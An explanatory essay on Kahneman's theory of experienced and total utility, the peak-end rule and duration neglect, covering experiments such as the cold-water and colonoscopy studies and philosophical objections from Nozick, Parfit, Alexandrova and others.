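A *utility profile* gives the level of instant utility at each moment of an episode. An observer can join two profiles end to end, even if the episodes happened on different days. For example, a patient's two colonoscopies can form a single profile that omits the time between them. Similarly, a safari in Kenya and later evenings spent showing slides of it can count as one extended outcome.

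Kahneman and colleagues propose three conditions, or axioms, for ranking profiles by total utility:

- *Neutral stretches*: adding a stretch that feels neither good nor bad changes nothing.
- *Better moments*: making some moments feel better never makes the whole worse.
- *Better parts*: replacing one part of an episode with a better part makes the whole better.

The condition on neutral stretches makes it possible to compare episodes of different lengths. It also means that total utility can't be an average, because adding a neutral hour to an hour at 4 lowers the average from 4 to 2. Kahneman did define happiness over a period as average utility, which is harmless when the periods are equally long.

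The condition on better parts matters most. It implies *separability*, meaning that if one way of spending an hour is better than another, it remains better whatever the person feels before and after.

With a technical assumption about continuity, the three conditions hold exactly when total utility ranks profiles by

∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is instant utility at time t and v is a function that converts each level of feeling into a value. The function v never decreases, and v(0) = 0. In other words, an observer converts each moment into a value and adds up the values over time.

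The proof first divides an episode into short slices of equal length, with a constant feeling in each. Given separability, a theorem that W. M. Gorman published in 1968 implies that an observer can score each slice and add up the scores. The scoring rule could still differ between slices, for example by counting later ones more, but the condition on neutral stretches rules this out. Adding neutral slices before or after a slice of pleasure doesn't change the total value, so the position of the pleasure makes no difference and one scoring rule works for every slice. As the slices get shorter, the sum becomes an integral.

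The function v is needed because the ratings may give only the order of feelings. A rating of −5 is worse than −3, but not necessarily by any particular amount. In Mitrouchev's example, an observer judges that one minute at −5 is as bad as two minutes at −3. This means v(−5) is twice v(−3), so ten minutes at −5 are as bad as twenty at −3. Adding up the raw ratings for each minute would give −50 and −60, wrongly making the shorter pain look better.

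The theorem does not explain where such judgements come from. Two doctors with different versions of v could accept all three conditions, look at the same profiles and still disagree about whether a short, severe pain is worse than a long, mild one.

Stronger measurement removes this freedom. Suppose equal steps on the scale represent equal differences in feeling, so that a minute's improvement from −9 to −8 is worth as much as one from 2 to 3. Kahneman and colleagues express this as a fourth condition, that raising two profiles by the same amount for equally long never changes which is better. If this holds, along with the conditions on neutral stretches and better moments, v is no longer needed and an observer can rank profiles by ∫ u(t) dt, the area in Edgeworth's drawing. If the total utility of two joined profiles is also the sum of their separate totals, the observer can also say that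 one holiday was twice as good as another.

### Order, length and added pain

Total utility depends on a sum, so it is affected by how long the person spends at each level but not by the order of the moments. An hour at −2 followed by an hour at 5 is worth as much as the same two hours in reverse order.

The date of a feeling doesn't affect how much it counts towards total utility either. Total utility is not assessed from any particular moment, so no feeling is further away than another. Economists usually allow people to give later outcomes less weight, though, because someone making a decision sees the future from the present.

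Mitrouchev objects that people may have reasons to give some times more weight than others. He imagines a man whose feelings rate −2 when he gets up for work and 7 when he plays with his cat in the evening. The man may think that evenings count for more because he cares more about the cat. But if he played with the cat in the morning, the extra weight would presumably move to the morning. His reason concerns the activity rather than the time, so the example casts doubt on the view that only feelings count rather than on equal weighting of times.

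Giving some times more weight just because of when they fall is harder to defend. Mitrouchev cites Derek Parfit's example of a man who is indifferent to any future pain that falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose a painful operation on Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to mind pain less.

The length of an experience matters as much as its intensity. If an hour of pleasure leads to nine hours of pain, the whole is good only if the pleasure is on average more than nine times as intense as the pain, after any conversion by v. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that neglecting how long each part lasts keeps some addicts from regretting their addiction.

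The conditions also imply that adding pain to an episode can't improve it. Adding a neutral stretch to the end doesn't change total utility. Making that stretch painful can't raise total utility, because reversing the change would make those moments better, and making moments better never lowers total utility. Someone who rejects the condition on better parts can still accept this conclusion, because the argument doesn't use that condition. People's memories don't follow the same rule, because people judge an episode largely by its most intense moment and its last one.

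### Why activities are not separable

The condition on better parts would be false if the parts were activities. Kahneman and colleagues give the example of choosing between a strenuous walk and a book for the afternoon. The better choice depends on whether the person spent the morning playing tennis or working at a computer.

They avoid the problem by applying the condition to feelings. A walk after tennis may be exhausting and have low instant utility, while the same walk after a morning at a desk has high instant utility. The afternoon's ratings already include the effect of the morning, so an observer with those ratings does not need to count it again.

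Mitrouchev is not persuaded, citing John, who likes football and beer. If John plays first, the football is a 6 and the beer a 7, for a total of 13. If he drinks first, the beer is a 5 and the football a −3, for a total of 2. Mitrouchev asks how the order can be irrelevant when it changes the total. But the total changes because the order affects how much John enjoys each activity. The theorem implies only that a 6 followed by a 7 is worth the same as a 7 followed by a 6, which John's case does not test.

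A thought experiment from Kahneman, which Mitrouchev also discusses, is a better test. A man unexpectedly wins $500, then $10,000, and then suddenly dies. The opposite order would have been worse for him, because he would have enjoyed the $500 less after winning $10,000. But if we know only that he had two pleasures just before he died, one much greater than the other, Kahneman saw no compelling reason to care which came first.

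Mitrouchev thinks the man's death adds nothing to the argument, but it presumably serves to remove after-effects. If the man had lived, ending on the greater pleasure might have improved his mood that evening, and the evening's ratings would have included this. Someone could still hold that a day that gets better is preferable to one that gets worse, even if both contain the same feelings, but this view rejects separability and no measurement could refute it.

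Including every influence in the ratings makes them less useful for planning. John cannot tell from his rating of a beer after football how much he would enjoy one before it. Mitrouchev suggests that separability requires a minimum time between experiences. If the football and the beer were a week apart, swapping them would probably not change how either felt. This would often help, but a safari can affect how someone feels for years.

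Read doubts that separable episodes exist. A guest is excited to be invited to a party, looks forward to it, enjoys it and later remembers it, and Read thinks that its effect on her feelings never quite disappears. To judge the party on its own, an observer would need what Read calls *personal independence*: the party would have to add the same amount of total utility to any life. Read could not think of a real example. An observer can extend the episode to include anticipation and memory, but some effects will fall outside it unless it covers the person's whole life. Read tentatively concludes that there may be very few cases, or none, in which anyone can use total utility to compare episodes.

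This is compatible with the theorem, which ranks profiles whatever caused them, but it is a serious problem for using the ranking to choose between activities. Still, most choices require less than personal independence. If one of two treatments involves an extra hour of severe pain, a doctor doesn't need to know exactly how much each would add to the patient's life, as long as the after-effects are unlikely to outweigh the hour. That is not always a safe assumption, because a frightening procedure may keep a patient away from the next one.

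The man with the toasters comes unusually close to Read's standard because he forgets every shock. Most people would remember a shock and dread using the toaster again, so it would affect how later mornings felt.

### Comparing feelings at different times

An observer can add up feelings from different times only if the same rating means the same thing each time. Kahneman and colleagues assume that it does, but concede that it probably doesn't when situations differ radically, such as a person's infancy and adulthood.

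Mitrouchev's more ordinary example is a woman who becomes rich enough to afford caviar and then gets less pleasure from tuna. Suppose her rating of a tuna lunch falls from 6 to 4. The rating alone can't show whether she enjoys the lunch less, in which case 4 is right, or enjoys it as much as before but has become a harsher judge, in which case it should still count as a 6.

Mistakes about the zero point can be especially serious because they add up over time. Suppose someone rates each of her 16 waking hours at 0.5, for a total of 8. If those hours were in fact slightly unpleasant and should have been rated −0.5, the total is −8 and the day was bad. Moving the zero changes the totals of two equally long episodes by the same amount, so it does not change their ranking, as long as the ratings need no conversion by v. If one episode is longer, moving the zero can reverse the ranking.

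It may also matter whether the observer measures duration by clock time or by felt time, since a minute of pain can seem much longer than a minute of pleasure. Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and felt duration*, argues that no known account of felt time makes it plausible that felt time is what counts for how well someone's life goes, natural as that idea is. If that is right, the clock time that Kahneman and colleagues use may be the best available measure.

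### When feeling is the relevant standard

None of these conditions implies that people ought to pursue good feelings. Despite their paper's title, Kahneman and colleagues do not endorse Bentham's view that pleasure and pain are the masters of human action. They apply their theory only where "a separate value judgment designates experienced utility as a relevant criterion". They add that this restriction excludes some outcomes but certainly not all.

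They do not explain how to recognise the cases where it applies. Read suggests that the judgement depends partly on whether a measurement captured everything the person felt and whether the episode was independent of the rest of her life. But someone could accept both points and still deny that feeling is what matters. A climber may know exactly how cold and frightened she will be on a mountain and still think the climb worthwhile. The faulty toaster is an easier case, because the shock serves no purpose that the man cares about.

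An observer could still integrate over time but add up something other than pleasure. *A Theory of Experienced Utility and Utilitarianism* starts from a person's preferences between experiences and derives an integral over time of the intensity of those preferences. On this approach, the cold hours on the mountain might count in the climb's favour. But the person's preferences must satisfy the theory's axioms, and those of inconsistent people may not.

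The observer therefore still needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, because even a perfect record of the climber's feelings would not show whether her fear should count against the climb.

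## How the memory of an episode differs from the episode

The man with the two toasters remembers nothing of the shock, but people with ordinary memories can usually say how bad an experience was, and they rely on such judgements when deciding whether to repeat it. In the early 1990s, Kahneman and several colleagues began comparing these judgements with ratings people gave during the experience. They found that remembered utility is close to the average of the ratings at the most intense moment and at the end, a pattern known as the *peak-end rule*, and that the length of an episode has little effect on how people remember it, which they called *duration neglect*.

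Unlike remembered utility, total utility includes every moment of an episode. In an early experiment, Varey and Kahneman showed participants series of discomfort ratings from 0 to 10, supposedly given every five minutes by someone exposed to something unpleasant, such as loud drilling. Participants judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be much less bad than 2-5-8. The longer series contains more total discomfort (19 against 15), but the average of its peak and end is lower (6 against 8). Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, report that the peak and end accounted for 94 percent of the variation in participants' judgements, and that adding duration explained only another 3 percent.

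### Films and colonoscopies

Fredrickson and Kahneman then tested people on experiences they had themselves. Participants watched 16 plotless films. Half were pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and half were unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each film had a short version of about 45 seconds and a long version of about two minutes, with similar content. Each participant saw half the films in the short version and half in the long one. They rated their feelings continuously as they watched, and afterwards rated their overall pleasure or discomfort.

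The average of peak and end correlated with these overall ratings at 0.77 for pleasant films and 0.69 for unpleasant ones, where 1 is a perfect correlation. With peak and end held constant, the length of the film was almost uncorrelated with the overall ratings (0.06 and −0.02).

Participants might have thought that "overall" meant their strongest feeling. So in another experiment, participants ranked the unpleasant films to help the researchers compile a videotape that would upset future viewers as little as possible. The films' length again made no difference. But Ariely and Loewenstein (2000), in *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?*, point out that participants may have expected the researchers to decide for themselves how long each clip would run.

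Redelmeier and Kahneman studied patients having colonoscopies at a hospital in Toronto. The patients rated their discomfort every 60 seconds and later rated the total pain. The procedures took 23 minutes on average, ranging from 4 minutes to more than an hour. Ratings of total pain correlated at 0.67 with the peak-end average and at only 0.03 with duration. The pattern was the same when patients ranked the procedure among other unpleasant experiences, such as stubbing a toe or visiting the dentist.

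Giving a rating every minute could have made the worst and last moments stand out. To check this, the researchers had an observer estimate the discomfort of 53 other patients, who gave no ratings during the procedure. The peak-end average of the observer's estimates still correlated at 0.71 with what those patients said afterwards.

Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people evaluate an episode by forming an impression of a typical moment and reacting to that. The impression is more like a collage than a memory of any one instant, and the peak and the end contribute a lot to it. It doesn't include duration, even when the person knows exactly how long the episode lasted. Similarly, rats' fear after repeated electric shocks depends on the strength of the shocks but not their duration.

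### Why a high correlation is not enough

A correlation of 0.67 or 0.77 between remembered discomfort and the peak-end average does not show that people remember their experiences wrongly. Suppose a patient has three equally long procedures and rates her discomfort during them as 2-4-3, 4-6-5 and 6-8-7. The totals are 9, 15 and 21, and the peak-end averages are 3.5, 5.5 and 7.5. If she remembered the totals perfectly, her later ratings would still have a correlation of exactly 1 with the peak-end averages. The relationship is less exact in real episodes, but those with the worst peaks often have the highest totals too.

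The near-zero correlation between patients' ratings and duration is better evidence of a mistake, because an hour of pain is much worse than ten minutes of equally intense pain. But each patient rated only one colonoscopy, perhaps by comparing it with what they expected a colonoscopy to be like. Ariely and Loewenstein also doubt that people are used to adding up pain, and compare asking them to do so to asking for the "total windiness" of a morning. A patient who reported roughly how bad the pain was per minute, rather than in total, may not have misremembered anything.

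A more convincing test would compare a short episode with a longer one that contains all the same pain plus more. Anyone who remembers the longer episode as less painful is making a mistake, whatever scale they use.

### Choosing the longer of two pains

Kahneman and colleagues ran this test with 32 male students at the University of California. In the short trial, each student held one hand in moderately painful 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he held his other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to about 15°C. Most students found this less painful, but still painful. Half the students had the long trial first. After both trials, the experimenter told each student he would have to repeat one and asked him to choose which.

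Of the 32 students, 22 (69 percent) chose the long trial. The researchers repeated the experiment with 37 people who did not rate their pain during the trials, and 24 of them (65 percent) chose the long trial.

In the original experiment, 21 students reported that their pain fell by at least two points on the 14-point scale during the extra 30 seconds. On average, it fell from 8.5 to 4.4. For simplicity, suppose their pain was 8.5 throughout the first minute and then fell steadily. Their total pain over the first minute is then 8.5 × 60 = 510. The next 30 seconds, at an average of 6.45, add about 194.

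| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Total pain | 510 | about 704 |
| Average of peak and end | 8.5 | 6.45 |
| Average over the whole trial | 8.5 | about 7.8 |

Of the 21 students who felt the pain ease as the water warmed, 17 chose the long trial, which had more total pain but a lower peak-end average. The other 11 students felt little or no improvement, so their peak-end averages were about the same for both trials. The peak-end rule predicts that they would split about evenly, and 5 of them chose the long trial.

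Pain probably built up during the first minute, which the table ignores, and adding up raw ratings assumes that each step on the scale is equally large. Neither simplification affects which trial was worse, because the students' ratings were nearly identical in the first 60 seconds of both. The buildup matters more for the last row of the table, which suggests that students who went by the plain average would also choose the long trial. If their pain rose slowly at first, the extra 30 seconds could have raised the average instead of lowering it.

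Schreiber and Kahneman found the same preference with unpleasant sounds. One pair consisted of a ten-second sound at 78 decibels and the same sound followed by four more seconds at 66 decibels. Participants heard the two one right after the other, so they had little time to forget anything, yet they tended to choose the longer one when asked which they would rather hear again. The preference persisted over a series of ten choices, five of which were between a long sound and a short one.

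### Whether the choice is a considered preference

Kahneman and colleagues call choosing the long trial a mistake. None of the students mentioned an advantage that would make the extra pain worthwhile, and all of them took their hands out quickly once they were allowed to. They also felt more relief after the short trial, so relief doesn't explain why they chose the long one. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that any student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have preferred to keep his hand in the water.

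In unpublished experiments, people choosing between descriptions of a long and a short trial almost always took the short one. When people judged such descriptions one at a time, most followed the peak-end rule. So the preference for more pain seems to depend on considering each episode separately, and to disappear when people can see that the long trial contains the short one.

This suggests that the students' choice did not reflect a considered preference for the longer trial. It resembles paying too much for electricity more than Nora's conflicting choices about the mug, because anyone who wants less pain has a clear reason to choose the short trial. But the evidence is indirect, since the people comparing descriptions had not felt the water, and nobody showed the students a record of their own pain and let them choose again. One student did mutter, after comparing the lengths of the trials,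 that his choice "doesn't seem to make much sense".

A person could also choose the long trial deliberately, to have a less unpleasant memory. That would be a considered preference, and calling it a mistake would require arguing that memories matter less than the pain itself. Kahneman and colleagues found no sign that their students had reasoned this way. The students seem simply to have compared their memories of the two trials and picked the one they disliked less.

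### Forgetting an episode or misjudging it

Many of the students remembered which trial was longer but did not use that information when choosing, so forgetting does not fully explain these results. Afterwards, 17 of the 32 correctly said that the long trial had lasted longer, 9 saw no difference and 6 thought it had been shorter. Their choices correlated at 0.80 with which trial they thought had caused more discomfort overall, but at only 0.16 with which they thought had lasted longer.

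People make similar judgements about episodes they don't have to remember, as with the ratings of drilling noise. *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* reports three studies in which participants read descriptions of whole lives. They rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly as better than one that continued for some more, mildly pleasant years, and a terrible life as more desirable if it had some extra years that were bad, but less so. Memory can't explain either result. Some participants may sincerely believe that a life should end on a high point, which is harder to dismiss as a mistake than choosing a longer spell in cold water.

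The way an episode is presented can also affect whether people neglect its duration. *Duration neglect by numbers* (Liersch and McKenzie, 2009) reports three experiments in which duration neglect could disappear when people saw someone's discomfort as a graph instead of a list of numbers. The graphs seem to have made duration easier to combine with intensity, but did not make people pay more attention to duration. Liersch and McKenzie suggest that people who don't have to remember an experience will use all of its moments to judge it if the format allows it.

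People may also form their evaluation while the episode is still happening. In one experiment in *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation* (Mason, Ward and colleagues, 2026), 88 people saw sequences of seven numbers. Each sequence was worth the average of its numbers in an imaginary currency. People bid for each sequence and recalled as many of its numbers as they could. Most people's bids fitted either the average of all the numbers shown or a mixture of that and the average of the numbers they recalled. Only a few seemed to rely on recall alone.

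If people evaluate pain the way the participants averaged numbers, a patient's later rating may be partly a running judgement she formed during the procedure. But pain may work differently, since the participants knew they were supposed to work out an average and the numbers caused them no pain.

### When people take length into account

Preferring the longer of two pains does not prove that someone ignores length. Ariely and Loewenstein imagine a person who adds up her discomfort ratings, then adds the change from the second-to-last rating to the last. She gives 2-5-8 a score of 15 + 3 = 18, and 2-5-8-4 a score of 19 − 4 = 15. She counts every moment fully but still prefers the longer series because it ends with an improvement. The students in the cold-water experiment could likewise have chosen more pain because they cared about length but cared even more about how the trial ended.

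Leaving length out of a rating can also be sensible. If a colleague asks how your trip to the Grand Canyon was, she probably wants to know whether the place is worth visiting. You would mislead her by saying "wonderful" because you had two weeks of slightly pleasant days there, or "awful" because you had only one superb day. Such ratings can also be useful to the people who make them, since someone who remembers how unpleasant a treatment was per minute can allow for the length of the next one when deciding whether to have it.

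To test whether people pay more attention to length when they have a reason to, Ariely and Loewenstein played them 27 annoying sounds lasting 10, 15 or 22.5 seconds. Some people rated each sound separately. Others rated it against a standard sound, named the payment they would need to hear it again, or chose between hearing it again and hearing the standard. The table gives the effect of length on their answers, on a scale where 0 is no effect:

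| | Each sound alone | Compared with a standard sound |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Decision | 0.33 (payment) | 0.30 (choice) |

In the separate ratings, length mattered much less than the peak (0.44) or the end (0.39). In the other three groups, length mattered about as much as the peak and the end. These figures depend on the range of lengths and volumes in the experiment, but the groups can still be compared because all four heard the same sounds. Most of the experiments that found almost complete duration neglect asked people to rate single episodes, the kind of rating in which Ariely and Loewenstein found the least attention to length.

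Their defence of such ratings does not apply to the cold-water choices, because the students knew they would repeat one of the trials exactly and so had good reason to consider its length.

Schreiber and Kahneman also found that people rated unpleasant sounds as worse when they lasted longer, but the extra length made the rating worse by about the same amount whether the sound was loud or quiet. This still departs from total utility, by which ten extra seconds of a severe electric shock should matter much more than ten extra seconds of a mild one. Someone who treated them alike could make very bad decisions.

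In *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"* (2000), Kahneman and his critics Ariely and Loewenstein agree there is considerable evidence that people pay particular attention to the peaks and final moments of an experience, and to whether it is getting better or worse.

### Peaks and ends against the plain average

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results on the peak-end rule. The average correlation between peak-end scores and later evaluations was 0.581 (95 percent confidence interval 0.487 to 0.661). The first moment, the least intense moment and the trend were each more weakly correlated with evaluations, and duration had essentially no effect. But the plain average of all the moments predicted evaluations about as well as the peak and end did.

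The evidence for duration neglect is better than the evidence that people rely specifically on peaks and ends. Even if people remembered an episode by the average of its moments, they would misjudge total well-being when episodes differed in length.

Peaks, ends and averages are hard to separate because they tend to rise and fall together. Ariely and Loewenstein had the same difficulty with their sounds. In the separate ratings, a model based on peak, end and duration explained 63 percent of the variation in a typical person's answers, while one based on average intensity, final trend and duration explained 61 percent.

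It is also unclear whether an ending gets extra weight just because it comes last. Psychologists who reproduced several of the findings behind this idea concluded that other processes produced them. This makes the peak-end rule less convincing as an explanation, but it doesn't undermine the cold-water result, since the students still chose more pain.

The rule seems to work less well for complicated experiences. Most of the early experiments used short episodes that were either pleasant or unpleasant throughout, and participants underwent them passively. In *From Experience to Memory*, Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019) showed 40 students a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes, in which two scientists celebrate bringing an android to life before one of them kills the other. The students retold the story and rated how positive or negative they had felt during each part. They also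 rated the whole film, both immediately and about a week later.

Strijbosch and colleagues studied 40 students' ratings of one film. The most positive moment best predicted the immediate ratings, explaining 42 percent of the variation, compared with 29 percent for the average. A week later, the average explained 46 percent and the peak-end score 29 percent. They conclude that the peak-end rule does not generalise to richer experiences, but that is a broad conclusion to draw from one film and so few students. Their record of how the film felt also came from the students' memories, so it may have missed some of the difference between experience and memory they wanted to study.

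*End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Miron-Shatz, who used three national samples of people reconstructing their days episode by episode. The best predictor of how people evaluated a day was the average of its episodes, weighted by duration. People largely ignored how the day ended, and peaks mattered mainly when they compared one day with another. For holidays of 2 to 16 days, average daily happiness was also the best predictor of how happy people later said they had been.

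The influence of peaks and ends may also fade. In another study of holidays, peaks and ends predicted people's evaluations one day and three weeks after returning, but not after seven weeks. This is consistent with the Toronto colonoscopy patients, who still showed the peak-end pattern a month after the procedure. Li and colleagues explain that, as time passes, people may rely less on particular moments and more on what they know about the event in general. For example, someone might remember a holiday in Greece as good because holidays there are usually good.

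Recent studies have had mixed results. In *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, Xie and Li (2026) had 32 students learn four or eight words with a phone app. How the students later felt about the task correlated at 0.76 with the average of their peak and final feelings during it, but at only 0.31 with their average feeling across all pages. Students who learned eight words did not rate the task significantly differently from those who learned four, but with 16 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The longer task was also more work, so the experiment did not test duration alone.

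Xie and Li then added brighter colours and cartoon characters to the page that appeared when the words were finished, to the final page, or to both. Each change improved how a new group of 56 students remembered the task. But no group saw these decorations on an ordinary page in the middle, so the experiment can't show that the peak and the end matter more than other moments.

Li and colleagues surveyed 324 outpatients in Xinjiang a few minutes after they saw a doctor. Patients' trust in the doctor correlated at 0.86 with their rating of the end of the visit, 0.84 with their rating of the consultation and 0.83 with their rating of its high points. The correlations may be so similar because patients who liked the doctor rated everything highly. The researchers also chose in advance which moments would count as high points, so they did not really test the peak-end rule.

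The largest of the recent studies is more favourable to the rule. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, used 131,575 ratings that 1,889 people gave during their everyday lives. Peaks and ends disproportionately influenced how people later judged their well-being over the whole period. The size of the effect depended on whether the researchers asked a general or a more specific question, and on whether they defined a peak or an end as a single moment, a day or a week.

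Scharbert and colleagues think that better questions could therefore reduce the bias. Kahneman and colleagues similarly suggested in 1997 that researchers ask people separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average, and then combine the answers. This would deal with duration neglect, provided that the peak and the end don't distort people's estimates of the average.

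## The argument for counting experience as it is lived

Most students in the cold-water experiment chose to repeat the trial that contained more pain. Suppose a researcher had to choose for one of them, and had both a continuous record of his pain and his later opinion that the long trial was less bad. The argument for going by the record is roughly as follows:

1. Where feeling is the relevant standard, an episode is as good or bad as the moments it contains.
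2. A moment counts equally whenever it occurs.
3. The ratings people give afterwards largely leave out how long the episode lasted.
4. So where feeling is the relevant standard, those who act for a person should go by total utility and not by later ratings.

The argument assumes that acting for people means getting them the best result. A researcher who instead thought it meant doing what people ask would give the student the long trial.

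Kahneman and colleagues restricted their theory to cases where feeling is the relevant standard, but Kahneman sometimes went further. In 1999 he wrote that policy should aim to raise people's "objective happiness" rather than their satisfaction. He calculated objective happiness from people's ratings of each moment. A year later he called it only one part of a good life, though a significant one. Alexandrova (2005), in *Subjective Well-Being and Kahneman's 'Objective Happiness'*, compares these statements and finds no consistent position in them. Without the restriction, the argument depends on the much stronger claim that nothing matters except how people feel.

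### Lives that feel the same

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. A user would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, believing that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, and the machine would give us only the feeling of both.

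If Nozick is right, two lives can contain the same feelings without being equally good. That would refute the view, which *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy* describes as highly controversial, that well-being consists only of good experiences. But it would not refute the restricted premise. For example, a patient choosing between two painkillers has no reason to worry that the better one will put her out of touch with reality.

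People might also refuse the machine because they distrust it or don't want to leave the life they have. Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine that they were already in the machine and could leave. When he told them only that their real lives were very different, about half preferred to stay. If contact with reality mattered as much as Nozick thought, more of them should have wanted to leave. Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues disagree about Nozick's argument. One of the four accepts it, two reject it, and the fourth is ambivalent because of experiments like De Brigard's.

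Read gives the example of Vincent van Gogh, who, at least according to legend, struggled all his life to master painting and got no reward for it. A record of his feelings might well look worse than that of someone with an unremarkable, happy life, yet he might still have preferred his own life. His brother Theo supported him with money, and would arguably have served him badly by paying him to take up a more cheerful trade instead.

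### What to record at each moment

Kahneman described instant utility as the strength of a person's disposition to continue or interrupt what she is experiencing. In *Happiness and Subjective Desire Satisfaction*, Feldman (2007) reads several of Kahneman's formulations as versions of the theory that people are happy when they want their present experiences to continue.

Feldman later objected to this theory in a book. Zimmerman explains in *What Is This Thing Called Happiness?*, a review of the book, that some people thrive on change and would be unhappy if even an enjoyable experience continued. Others are curious and want an experience to continue even though they aren't enjoying it. Alexandrova adds the case of someone who finds a drug pleasant but wishes she could escape it.

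These cases are a problem for Kahneman's definition, but less so for the experiments, because the colonoscopy patients rated their discomfort rather than how much they wanted to continue.

In Feldman's own theory, a person's happiness at a moment depends on how pleased or displeased she is about the things on her mind. He imagines a woman with severe chronic pain who takes a drug that greatly reduces it. She is still in pain, but she is happy because she is so pleased about the improvement. A record of her pain would not show that she is happy. Similarly, a frightened climber might be pleased to be on the mountain and so score above zero.

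Feldman, like Kahneman, calculates happiness over a period by adding up its moments. They disagree about what to measure at each moment, but someone could accept Feldman's measure and keep the rest of the argument.

### Changing one's mind about a good feeling

Alexandrova's main objection is that people sometimes learn only later what an experience was worth to them. She imagines being elated at a rival's failure, then feeling ashamed of her elation. If the elation rates 5 for two hours and the shame rates −2 for one hour, total utility is 10 − 2 = 8, so the episode counts as good. Looking back, she may decide that the elation was not real happiness and should not count, which would leave only the −2.

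Kahneman could reply that the shame is already in the record. Alexandrova accepts this but thinks it is not enough. The shame lowers the total because it is unpleasant, whereas she discounts the elation because it was wrong to be elated.

She also discusses L. W. Sumner's example of a woman who is happy for years with a partner who is secretly using her. When the woman finds out, she might decide that those years were good anyway, that she had been happy but not doing well, or that she had been neither happy nor doing well. Alexandrova thinks all these judgements can be reasonable. The usual justification for relying on people's own reports is that each person is the best judge of her own well-being. It would be odd to accept a woman's ratings for that reason and then refuse to let her revise them when she learns something important.

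This is a convincing objection to using objective happiness as a general measure of well-being. It is less damaging to the restricted argument, because Alexandrova grants that nobody can change how a past moment felt. The deceived woman is deciding how much her past feelings should count, given what else she cares about, rather than correcting a mistake about what she felt. She is therefore also deciding whether feeling is the relevant standard for those years.

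Alexandrova thinks the right method depends on the situation. In a colonoscopy, avoiding needless pain is plausibly all that matters, so adding up moments is the right method. In courts and prisons, fairness matters more than how the participants feel. For services that support disabled people, feelings matter alongside dignity and autonomy. In that case, she suggests showing people the record of their feelings and letting them revise it in light of their values.

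The researcher could also show the student his record from the cold-water experiment and ask whether he had some reason to want the longer trial anyway.

### Wanting pain to be over

Total utility gives an hour of pain last week the same weight as an hour next week. Few people feel this way about their own pain, as Parfit showed with a thought experiment in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines waking up in hospital, where he has gone for a painful operation that has to be done without anaesthetic. The hospital gives patients a drug afterwards that makes them forget the operation. The nurse can't remember whether he is the patient who had a ten-hour operation yesterday or the one who will have a one-hour operation later today.

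Parfit would much rather learn that he had the ten-hour operation, even though his life would then contain nine more hours of pain, and most people seem to agree.

People care more about their own future pain than about their past pain, but it doesn't follow that past pain was any less bad. Two days ago, with both possible operations still ahead, Parfit would have hoped for the shorter one. His preference has since reversed, but the amount of pain in each possible life hasn't changed. It seems more plausible that his preference depends on what he still has to dread than that ten hours of agony became less bad once it was over.

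Someone acting for Parfit can affect only his future pain, and his wish for pain to be over gives her no reason to choose ten hours of it instead of one.

The preference also seems much weaker when the pain is someone else's. Parfit imagines living in exile and hearing that his mother is ill and will suffer for months before she dies. He then learns that the news was out of date and she has already suffered for those months and died. He doubts he would be greatly relieved. Someone acting for another person is in a similar position, so giving past and future pain equal weight is more natural for her than for the patient.

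Ignoring past pain can even leave people worse off if they are also cautious about risk. The philosopher Tom Dougherty has argued this with a case along the following lines. A patient will receive one of two treatments, with equal chances, and will forget each session:

| | Tuesday | Thursday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early treatment | 4 hours of pain | 1 hour | 5 hours |
| Late treatment | none | 3 hours | 3 hours |

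On Monday, a doctor offers her a pill that takes 29 minutes off Thursday's pain if she is having the early treatment, but adds 30 minutes if she is having the late one. The early treatment is the worse possibility, so she takes the pill to make it less bad. By Wednesday she doesn't know which treatment she is having and no longer cares about Tuesday's pain, so the late treatment now seems worse. The doctor offers a second pill, which takes 29 minutes off the late treatment and adds 30 to the early one, and she takes that too. Whichever treatment she has, she ends up with one more minute of pain than if she had refused both pills. If she had still counted Tuesday's pain on Wednesday, she would have refused the second pill.

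The example gives anyone planning a patient's whole treatment a reason to count all of its pain equally, even though one minute makes little difference and some people think it is perfectly rational to be glad that pain is over.

People also tend to give less weight to pain in the distant future. Kahneman and colleagues point out that this favours actions with immediate benefits and long-term harm, including many self-destructive habits. Giving equal weight to every moment, whenever it occurs, avoids this bias.

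### Pain that nobody remembers

Parfit's patient knows that the operation hurts, but in *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain* (1978), Dennett discussed a case in which patients wouldn't know even that. The drug curare paralyses people without dulling pain. Dennett reports that doctors in the 1940s used it as if it were a general anaesthetic, and that patients lay still during surgery but afterwards complained bitterly of having felt everything. If doctors also gave patients a drug that erased their memory of the surgery, they wouldn't complain afterwards.

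Suppose a hospital offers a choice between a real anaesthetic and this combination, which is a little cheaper. Patients wake up equally calm after either one, remember nothing and are equally willing to come back, so no later rating or choice could distinguish the two. Presumably almost everyone would still pay extra for the anaesthetic, which suggests that they think pain matters even if they will forget it.

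Suppose the doctor promises the anaesthetic but secretly uses the cheaper drugs. The patient feels no dread beforehand and never learns what happened, yet the doctor has done something terrible to her. The obvious explanation is that she spent the operation in agony. So even if patients would pay for the anaesthetic only to avoid dread, the agony itself seems to matter.

The case is strong evidence against judging episodes only by how people remember them, but it doesn't show that a forgotten hour of pain is as bad as a remembered one. Most people would say the remembered hour is worse, and someone who measures well-being by adding up moments can agree, because remembering the pain may cause further distress.

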